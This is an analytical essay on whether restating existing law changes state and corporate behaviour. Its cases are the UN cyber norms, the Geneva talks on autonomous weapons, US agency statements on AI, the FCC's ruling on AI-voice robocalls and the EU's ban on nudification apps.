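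In 2015 a larger group issued a report listing 11 voluntary norms. For example, states should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. Another norm asks states not to intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, through cyber operations that breach their obligations under international law, so read literally it forbids only what was already illegal. That December the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all members to be guided by the report.

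The next expert group broke up in 2017 because its members could not agree on how the rules on self-defence and the law of war apply. In 2021 a new expert group and a working group open to every UN member both reaffirmed the 2015 norms by consensus, and in 2025 members agreed to set up a permanent forum. All 193 states have accepted the text, so the cascade is complete if adoption means only that.

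States' conduct over the same years looks very different.

| Date | What happened | Whom governments blamed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Intruders cut the power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours | Russia |
| May 2017 | The WannaCry worm locked computers around the world, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments | North Korea |
| June 2017 | The NotPetya worm spread from Ukraine to shipping and drug companies and caused damage of around $10 billion | Russia |
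| February 2022 | Satellite modems failed in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe an hour before the Russian invasion | Russia |
| February 2024 | American agencies said that intruders had positioned themselves in energy, water and transport networks to disrupt them in a crisis | China |
| December 2025 | Intruders struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heating plant, whose customers kept their heat | Russia |

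The governments named deny involvement. The first of these attacks came on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms.

This record doesn't prove that the norms had no effect, because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. A state that holds back might instead do so because it fears retaliation or wants to keep its access for spying. But there is no sign that attacks declined after 2015 or after the 2021 reaffirmations, and the states accused most often had experts in the groups that wrote the texts.

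The norms have been more useful to accusers. When the EU blamed Russia for the satellite attack, it could say that Russia had broken expectations that Russia had accepted. Yet accusers often don't name a legal rule. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli lawyers, examined 11 cyber operations in a 2018 article and found that the states involved, even the victims, were reluctant to argue in legal terms. Governments that want freedom to hack others may not want to define the limits too precisely.

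States may be making progress by clarifying the law where repeating it achieved little. In 2024 the African Union and the EU each published a common position on how international law applies to cyber operations. Both take positions on disputed questions, such as whether breaking into another state's networks can violate its sovereignty even if nothing is damaged. A victim can cite such a position against a particular intrusion, which it can hardly do with a general statement that the law applies.

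### Chosen cases, great powers and decay

Much of the evidence for norm cascades comes from campaigns that succeeded. Any norm that spread to most states must have passed a third of them, whether or not a third is a tipping point. A test of the tipping point also has to include norms that reached a third of states and then stalled. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 members by late 2025, or 38% of UN members, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO country had joined. More than 120 states, close to two thirds, support new rules on autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty.

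Finnemore and Sikkink can answer that they never treated the cycle as inevitable. They discuss the temperance movement, which failed to spread its norm against alcohol even though many of its campaigners had also fought against slavery and for women's votes. They argue, drawing on Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. That may be true, but they proposed it after the results were known. They can also say that the nuclear treaty lacks critical states. This reply is reasonable only if analysts name the critical states in advance, since otherwise they can explain any failure by pointing to whoever stayed out. Burai and Hofmann still list showing the value of such theories empirically as one of the field's challenges.

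The bans on landmines and cluster munitions both spread fast although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Petrova, who studied both bans, argues that norms can take off partly because of such opposition. She therefore thinks a common objection to the landmine case, that the great powers did not join, misses how these norms grew. Her argument explains how a treaty can gain members without the powers that matter most for its purpose, but gaining members does not make those powers comply.

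The two cases suggest that a great power's signature is a weak guide to its behaviour. The United States rejected the landmine treaty but mostly acted as it required for about 30 years. Russia accepted the cyber norms, and other governments have accused it of breaking them ever since. Each state's behaviour followed what it had to gain from the prohibited conduct more closely than what it had signed. Washington or Beijing might therefore restrain some AI uses without joining a declaration, and joining one would be only weak evidence that they would comply.

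Theorists in the 1990s also wrote far more about how norms rise than about how they fall. In a 2009 article on the American treatment of prisoners after 2001, Ryder McKeown argued that a norm's life cycle can run backwards when officials who want to be rid of it campaign against it, much as others campaigned to establish it. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn (2012) studied norms that had disappeared and concluded that decay spreads when breaches go unpunished and other states copy them. In December 2025 the landmine campaign warned of similar decay, a "dangerous erosion of the global norm", in a statement quoted in Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges*.

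Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, two German political scientists, distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is right. They think disputes over application can strengthen a norm, since both sides take it for granted, while disputes over its validity are more likely to weaken it. The 1960s dispute over tear gas was about application. The Baltic and Polish ministers came closer to disputing validity, since they accepted that the treaty covered their mines but said that a country next to Russia should not be bound by it.

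Drafters can answer a dispute about how a norm applies by clarifying it. A dispute about whether the norm is valid is harder to answer, because the dissenting government already knows the rule and what others think of it. Restating the norm may still reassure the states that still accept it by showing that the others intend to keep it. On Panke and Petersohn's account, that reassurance will not last unless some of those states also penalize breaches. So far Finland's allies have not tried to do so, and states have mostly responded to breaches of the cyber norms with public accusations, a few sanctions, and indictments that cannot go to trial while the suspects stay in their own countries.

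## Autonomous weapons: restating the law of war for military AI

Governments have been restating the law of war for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the convention that also contains the blinding laser ban, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all members. In 2023 the members, now 128 states, asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days and adopted its report in September 2026.

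Its drafts show which parts of the law governments will repeat and which they resist spelling out. The table classifies the main clauses of the 18 December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS).

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Closest existing law | Class |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to these weapons and binds people and states, not machines | The law of war in general | Restatement |
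| No use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" | Additional Protocol I and customary law | Restatement |
| No use if the effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances | The protocol's ban on attacks whose effects an army cannot limit | Restatement on limiting effects; clarification on anticipating them |
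| No making, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Little, since the law of war mostly governs use | Extension |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply | None in those words; duties to spare civilians and take precautions | Clarification |
| Limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off | The duty to take precautions | Mostly extension, as a recommendation |
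| Legal review of new and modified weapons | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Restatement for members of the protocol; disputed for others |
| Realistic testing, training, and steps against biased data | Implicit in the duties of review and precaution | Extension, as a recommendation |
| Responsibility stays with people, and states investigate possible violations | Rules on command responsibility and on suppressing violations | Mostly restatement |

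### What the clauses would forbid

The ban on weapons "incapable" of lawful use would cover very few weapons, because it applies only to those with no lawful use. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes one civilian lorry in ten for a military one. Sending it over a busy city would be unlawful, but sending it against tanks in an empty desert could be lawful, so the ban would not cover it. The group chair's 2021 summary already had a nearly identical clause, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the group agreed two years later that states must not deploy systems that cannot comply with the law.

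The next ban matters more because it depends on the circumstances of each use. Commanders must already weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack, so they need some idea of what the weapon will do, but lawyers can disagree about how exact that idea must be. A commander who releases drones over a square kilometre for ten minutes can foresee roughly what they will hit, but it is much less clear that a commander can do so when releasing them over a whole district for a day. The clause leaves that question open, and the draft's recommended limits on area and duration would have helped to answer it.

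Article 36 leaves the same gap between a duty and the means of carrying it out. It requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break the law but prescribes no tests, and the state's lawyers can hardly assess software without test results. The December draft recommended "realistic simulations" of the places where the weapon would operate. In a United Nations transcript of the September debate, a delegate argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, partly because the algorithms may be biased.

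The clause on human judgement and control is the most contested. States disagreed about whether existing law requires human control over a weapon or only a lawful result, though nobody in Geneva argued that machines could bear legal responsibility. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, reported that the United States wanted the text to spell out existing IHL instead of setting a standard of human control. In March 2026 it proposed replacing the phrase with "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), and many delegations objected. The compromise was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

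The group also had to define the weapons it meant. On the last day, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understanding behind the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. A system counts if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers intended, whereas the laser protocol's definition depends on design. Members had rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. The chair distinguished a weapon that chooses among a class of targets, such as any tank in an area, from one sent against a particular formation that an officer has picked out, which does not clearly fit the definition as the first does.

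### What the group took out

The largest cut was the clause on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records the reasons the chair gave on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked "watering down existing obligations", so he deleted the paragraph. He had concluded that a weak restatement could do more harm than none, which is one way a declaration can backfire. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia asked for some mention of the risk of such weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

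An earlier cut concerned targets. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military "by nature", while others become lawful targets only because of how an army is using them. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to carrying passengers. If an autonomous weapon strikes an hour after someone programmed it, the bus may be a civilian object again. The ICRC therefore wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would have extended existing law.

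Drafters weakened that limit before they removed it. The ICRC cites the December 2025 draft as an example of a text that contained it, but the clause in that draft referred only to "military objects". That wording mostly repeated the ban on attacking civilian objects, although read literally, it would also have barred the weapons from targeting soldiers, who are not objects. The July 2026 draft listed four measures of human control, and the limit was not among them.

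The December draft omitted an earlier passage asking that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use, and Human Rights Watch asked for its return. The July draft restored it. The chair kept it in his September revision and added an explanation of the terms because some delegations did not regard them as agreed concepts in IHL. The passage was removed in the last two days. According to the chair's later account, the final text instead requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

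Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the final cuts to pressure from states including Russia and the United States. The cuts also removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the text from international law as a whole to IHL. Days earlier, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep the wider reference because it included human rights law (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

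Most of these cuts removed clarifications and extensions, so the final text is closer to a pure restatement than the December draft. But the cuts also removed the reference to wider international law, which includes human rights law. The International Court of Justice has held that human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict, though the United States and Israel dispute its reach abroad. A government could now argue from the removal that states deliberately left that law out, but the report does not claim to list all the law that applies.

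### Whether to restate, and for whom

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It added that such weapons could reduce harm in war, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with international humanitarian law but said each state should decide what form that control takes.

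This argument is partly right, because a government prepared to ignore the general ban on indiscriminate attacks is unlikely to obey the same ban restated for autonomous weapons. But if the detailed clauses only spelled out what Russia already accepts, it would have lost nothing by keeping them. Its objection is better understood as a dispute over who interprets the law. If a text limits how long and over how wide an area an autonomous weapon may operate, other governments can cite those limits when they object to a particular strike, whereas a general rule leaves the first interpretation to the army that carried it out.

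Like Russia, the United States opposes binding rules, but it favours voluntary norms. These can be more detailed than a treaty because governments risk less by accepting them. They are also quicker to revise as the technology changes, but any government is free to drop them.

Human Rights Watch said the first five paragraphs of the December draft's main part "largely reiterate" existing law. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that lack meaningful human control. The list of prohibitions still included systems lacking human control in November 2024, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC proposed additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL, including a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could target people without a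 significant risk of attacking the wounded or those trying to surrender. In March, Pakistan similarly argued that states should ask whether the safeguards meet today's problems and should not reject wording because older treaties lack it.

Other governments accepted a limited text as a minimum. Switzerland called the September revision a minimum basis for moving forward, provided that it did not weaken existing duties. Austria, which wanted far more, warned that without shared rules, many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria's warning is an argument for coordination, of the kind McAdams's focal point theory describes, and it would apply even if every government already accepted the law. Smaller states had asked for clarification earlier. In December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) quoted Ecuador's delegate as saying that it was unclear how IHL applied and "absolutely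 essential" to clarify it.

Türkiye's statement on 4 September shows how little a text that restates existing law can commit a state to. Türkiye joined the consensus on the Geneva text on the understanding that every "must" in it reflects only duties a state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it said that accepting the wording did not mean accepting that the rules are customary law, which would bind it even outside the Protocol. It added that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard. The judges in the Eichmann case could rely on states having "confirmed" existing law, but a court that cites the Geneva text against Türkiye will have to deal with a formal record that Türkiye did not accept the rules as customary law.

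### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the year. Just over 40 states backed negotiations on the basis of the draft when the March session opened, and more than 70 did by the end of that week, after a group of African states joined. By September, 76 states backed them, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. In November the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

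The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, a day longer than planned. Because they decide by consensus, opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

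A majority of states could not win over the rest, as Finnemore and Sikkink would predict when the holdouts are the critical states. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also reports that the countries with the technology are the reluctant ones. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked in 2023 for a treaty by the end of 2026, but the new timetable cannot produce even an agreed draft before 2028.

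### What earlier reaffirmations changed

Governments had made several statements of this kind before 2026. In 2019 the convention's members adopted 11 guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must review new weapons as their legal duties require. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It calls for legal reviews, testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The General Assembly passed resolutions affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, in votes of 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024.

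Military directives are the most promising place to look for effects, because soldiers and engineers have to follow them. The main American one, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, before the Geneva talks began. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In January 2023 the Pentagon added references to its own ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews, but left the sentence on human judgment unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

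Any influence of the 2019 principles on the revised directive is hard to see. The directive more plausibly influenced the Political Declaration, which appeared three weeks later and calls on other states to adopt much of what the Pentagon already required of itself. American compliance with the declaration is therefore weak evidence that it had an effect, for the same reason that British compliance with the cloning declaration was. A better test would be whether an endorsing state without such a policy wrote one because of the declaration, but nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison.

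The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States left this promise out of the final version that November. Whatever the reason, a declaration open to many signatories lost a clause that would have gone further than IHL, much as the Geneva text did three years later.

Britain's policy gives more reason to think that international discussion matters. In 2022 its defence ministry said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2024 the ministry issued a directive on dependable AI that turns its principles into requirements for people who develop and buy systems. The ministry's wording is close to that of the Geneva drafts, but British diplomats were helping to write those drafts, so the ministry may have influenced their wording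 rather than adopted it.

Legal reviews are harder to track because most states do not publish them. Article 36 has required members of Additional Protocol I to review new weapons since the 1970s, yet researchers have found formal review procedures in only a small minority of countries. Repeating the duty in 2019 gave governments without a procedure no new reason to create one. Secrecy may hide some effects, such as a lawyer sending a design back for changes.

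Practical guidance is the most visible new result of restating the law. According to UNODA (2026), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, presented a field manual during the 2026 sessions and ran workshops in which delegates worked through how IHL applies to realistic combat scenarios. In a report presented at a separate event, SIPRI urged states to use procurement to carry out their legal duties, since buyers specify how people will interact with a weapon before anyone builds it. A contract clause that requires a time limit on each mission would do more than another statement that IHL applies. But the manual and the report show what armies could do, and are not evidence that any army has changed a weapon.

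General Assembly votes also show how quickly a government can stop supporting a restatement. The United States supported the first resolution, but in November 2025, under a new president, it voted against a further one, which passed in committee by 156 to 5. Russia voted against all three.

### Weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In August, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality". That month, ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield. The Congressional Research Service had written in March that they were not yet in widespread development. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Warships, for example, have carried guns that can shoot down missiles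 by themselves since about 1980. It is also about evidence, because a wreck rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target.

Ukraine is the clearest case of autonomy spreading under pressure. By 2025 both sides were fitting small attack drones with software that follows a target the operator has chosen through the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the radio link. One Ukrainian maker said in 2023 that its drones had struck targets without any human choosing them. A drone that only follows a target its operator picked would probably fall outside the Geneva definition, as the chair explained it. So the text may not cover the most common form of autonomy in the war, and least is known about the more independent drones it does cover.

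The gain from autonomy (b in the earlier model) is large here, because a drone without autonomy software usually misses if it loses its link. Both armies have also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable because jamming cannot affect them, and the cable keeps the operator in control throughout. How much control a human keeps in this war has depended on jamming, cost and range, and there is no public sign that the 2019 principles or the General Assembly's votes affected it.

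In Gaza the main controversy concerns software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each one. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts check every target. Because a person approves the strike, such software isn't an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition, even if the approval is a formality. IHL still covers the strike. The December draft's recommendation against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is relevant here, but it applied only to autonomous weapons.

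American forces used Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, in the war on Iran that began in early 2026, while Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Varella treats that use, and the government's hostility to companies that limit their technology, as context for the American refusal to accept the term "human control" at the March session in Geneva. The connection is plausible but unproven, since American diplomats had resisted the term for years before any army used a language model.

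Nobody has publicly identified a weapon that a government withdrew, redesigned or declined to buy because of these reaffirmations. Classified reviews might contain such a case. But the United States made its decision on blinding lasers public within weeks because the Pentagon wanted credit for it. A government that gave up an autonomous weapon for legal reasons would have had the same incentive to say so during the twelve years of talks in Geneva.

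## AI products: telling companies that existing law already applies

Companies that break the law with an AI product can face fines, lawsuits and criminal charges, which states that break the law of war seldom do. A regulator's reminder to a company therefore carries an implied threat that the texts negotiated in Geneva lack. In April 2023, four American agencies that together enforce employment, lending, consumer protection and civil rights law issued a joint statement that their existing powers cover automated systems. Lina Khan, then chair of one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said there was "no AI exemption" from existing law.

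The joint statement mostly restated existing law, and no company appears to have publicly said that it changed a product because of it. In January 2025, after a change of president, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. The law stayed the same, and job applicants continued to sue Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. It was unclear whether a software vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. The EEOC had supported the applicants in a court filing in April 2024, and that July the judge accepted the agent theory at an early stage of the case. In May 2025 she let older applicants pursue an age discrimination claim together. The filing probably achieved more than the joint statement, because it addressed a disputed legal question before a judge who could decide it.

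A statement that existing law applies to AI is more believable when enforcement cases follow it. The Massachusetts attorney general advised companies in April 2024 that state consumer protection and anti-discrimination law covers AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims that its automated lending had put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at a disadvantage. The advisory could not have deterred Earnest, whose practices predated it, but the settlement gave other lenders a reason to take it seriously. The FTC, by contrast, gave companies less reason to believe such statements when it reversed one of its own cases. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and in December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the resulting order.

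### What the robocall ruling settled

The FCC's ruling on AI voices has left a fuller record. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and discouraged people from voting, according to Ramer (2025), *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had drafted the script and hired an acquaintance to clone the voice. He also chose the caller ID number, which belonged to a local political operative who was not involved, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

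The FCC had been asking since November 2023 whether the 1991 Act covered AI-generated voices. Its chair proposed a ruling about a week after the calls (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024), and the commission published it on 8 February.

The law was less doubtful than the publicity suggested. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), the text of the ruling, notes that no commenter opposed its conclusions. It also cites a 2023 opinion in which a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". That case concerned text messages, so the remark was not binding, but it indicated the judges' view. Kramer's message was also a recording, and a recorded message is "prerecorded" whatever software produced the voice, so for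 calls like his the ruling came close to restating existing law.

The ruling added more for software that listens and answers, because the commission refused to exempt technology said to match a live agent. The commission wrote that it wanted to stop businesses from exploiting "any perceived ambiguity", though few people had said the law was unclear.

The headline of the FCC's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstated the ruling. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that these calls remain legal with consent. A clinic that reads only the headline might give up a lawful reminder service, while a scammer has no reason to heed either the headline or the ruling.

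### From the ruling to a product

Lawyers were the first to react, with Wiley publishing its alert the day after the ruling. Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* urged companies that use AI voices to review their practices. Such alerts inform companies of a regulator's statement they would not read themselves, but they are not evidence that the companies changed anything.

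For a company that already had good legal advice, the ruling only slightly raised the expected cost of making AI-voice calls without consent. The 1991 Act lets people claim $500 for each unlawful call, and up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful. Suppose a telemarketer plans 100,000 such calls, so that losing a class action would cost it $50 million at the $500 rate, and suppose one such telemarketer in ten ends up in court. If its lawyers already thought it 90% likely that the Act covers the calls, its expected cost was $4.5 million (0.9 × 0.1 × $50 million). Raising the 90% to 99% adds $450,000. Few companies would go ahead at $4.5 million but stop at $4.95 million, so the ruling mattered mainly to those that had not asked a lawyer or whose software could hold a conversation.

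The ruling added little to the next steps, a developer's usage policy and the filters that enforce it, because the Act binds those who make or initiate calls and places no duty on a company that only sells voice software. ElevenLabs, whose software was reportedly used to clone Biden's voice, suspended the account responsible in January 2024, before the ruling. It also began to block clones of candidates in American and British elections. The scandal and the company's own rules were enough to prompt these measures. In March 2025 the testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical safeguard against cloning someone without permission, and only required users to tick a box or make a similar promise.

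The ruling placed AI calls under the 1991 Act, and standard American business liability policies have excluded claims under that Act since the mid-2000s. A company whose AI calls clearly fall under the Act therefore cannot expect its general insurer to pay for a lawsuit, so it bears more of the loss even without a new penalty. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims more broadly, but they were worried about unpredictable losses, a concern that a clear legal rule would reduce.

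Telephone companies can also stop a caller who ignores legal warnings. According to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, the FCC can fine violators and potentially block phone companies that fail to act against illegal AI-generated calls. These powers existed before the ruling, and the FCC had already sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the New Hampshire calls, according to the law firm Cooley (2024).

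### Fines, prosecutions and lawsuits

Most of the action against those responsible for the New Hampshire calls relied on laws that the ruling did not interpret.

| Action | Law | Result | Role of the AI-voice reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | $6 million fine, September 2024 | None, since the offence was showing a false number |
| FCC against the carrier Lingo | Rules on verifying callers' numbers | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | None |
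| New Hampshire prosecutors against Kramer | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all charges, June 2025 | None |
| League of Women Voters and three voters against two calling companies | Voting Rights Act, the 1991 Act and state election law | Agreed judgment, May 2025 | Relevant to one of several claims |
| The same plaintiffs against Kramer | The same laws | Default judgment for $22,500, late 2025 | Relevant to one claim, but Kramer never contested it |

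The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows that the largest penalty would still have been available if Kramer had hired a human impressionist and used the same false number. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that Kramer admitted at his criminal trial to creating the calls, and the jury still acquitted him. Prosecutors had to fit his conduct to particular offences, even though deceiving voters sounds obviously illegal.

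The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) shows that the civil suit did cite the part of the Act that the FCC had interpreted. Two of the companies involved in the calls settled. Kramer did not appear in court, so no judge had to hear arguments about AI voices. He told AP that he would not pay. Like the word "confirm" in the Genocide Convention, the FCC's ruling could support a claim about earlier conduct.

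Private suits are the larger threat to businesses that have money and are easy to find. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas that accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients for injury claims. Plaintiffs in such a case can quote the ruling instead of arguing about what "artificial" means.

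The FCC also promised state attorneys general "new tools" in its press release (FCC (2024)). They could already sue under the Act, and 26 of them had told the commission that any AI-generated human voice should count as artificial. The ruling added the commission's agreement with that reading.

### When courts no longer have to agree

That agreement now matters less. Many federal trial courts had treated the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 Act as binding in private lawsuits. On 20 June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about fax advertisements, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that trial judges must interpret the Act for themselves, and that they should respect the agency's view but are not bound by it.

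Another of the FCC's readings shows the risk that companies will rely on an agency's interpretation that a court may not accept. The commission has long treated a text message as a kind of call. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that texts are not "telephone calls" in private suits over do-not-call rules, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

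The ruling's reading of "artificial" to include AI voices should hold up better in court, since the word plainly describes a voice that no person is speaking. For the same reason, the ruling added little. An agency's clarification is most useful where the statute is unclear, but since McLaughlin, it is also most vulnerable in court in those cases.

The FCC can also change its position. In September 2026 it invited comments on a petition from Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without consent. Rouzer (2026) warned about the petition in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center. The proposal would limit the number of calls and let people opt out. Commissioner Anna Gomez opposed it, and it was still pending in October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political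 AI robocalls without consent* (2026). If the commission agreed, political calls much like Kramer's could be made without consent, though other laws would still cover the use of a false number.

### Robocall and fraud figures

YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received about 55 billion robocalls in 2023, the year before the ruling, and slightly under 53 billion in each of the next two years, a fall of about 4%. Volumes rose by about 9% between 2022 and 2023 with no comparable legal change, so a 4% change is ordinary.

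However, the losses to impostors that Americans reported to the FTC rose from $2.7 billion in 2023 to $2.95 billion in 2024. The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count complaints involving AI as a separate category. It recorded more than 22,000, with losses of nearly $900 million.

None of these series isolates the conduct that the ruling addressed. YouMail's total includes lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders, and does not separate AI voices from ordinary recordings. Many of the FBI's cases involve fake investment sites or messages, with no phone call. Since the FBI's category is new, nobody can compare it with the period before the ruling, and victims may not know that a voice was cloned. The ruling also took effect nationwide on the same day, so no states can serve as a comparison group. The figures are compatible with either a small deterrent effect on legitimate telemarketers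 or no effect, but they rule out a large fall in robocalls overall.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU chose a new ban for software that turns an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude. Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, added the ban to the AI Act's list of forbidden practices, and it has applied since 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers selling an AI system made to produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, selling an AI system without reasonable safety measures against producing them, and using one for that purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

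The EU ban on AI nudification apps partly restates existing law and partly extends it. Using AI to make child abuse images was already a crime in most of the EU, so for people who do this the ban restates the law and adds a penalty. Laws on nudified images of adults varied more between member states, which have until June 2027 to criminalise sharing them under a 2024 directive. The duty to build in safeguards extends the law, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of what companies must now add.

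Officials and lawyers disagreed about how much was missing from the earlier law. A member of the European Parliament who steered the bill told Euronews (2026) of a perceived "lacuna in the law". But when users of the platform X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos, the law professor Guido Noto La Diega argued that EU law already allowed regulators to make X change the feature or switch it off (University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*). Both can be right, because the earlier rules gave regulators much more power over a large platform such as X than over a small website that only offers to undress people in photos.

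The Grok affair is the clearest case of an AI developer changing a product after officials told it that existing law applied. X at first blamed its users' prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. On 9 January 2026 it restricted the image feature to paying users. Over the next three days Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, though reporters could still get some such images weeks later. The announcement came almost eleven months before the EU's ban applied, but by then X faced blocked access, possible fines and damage to its reputation around the world, as well as the argument that existing law applied.

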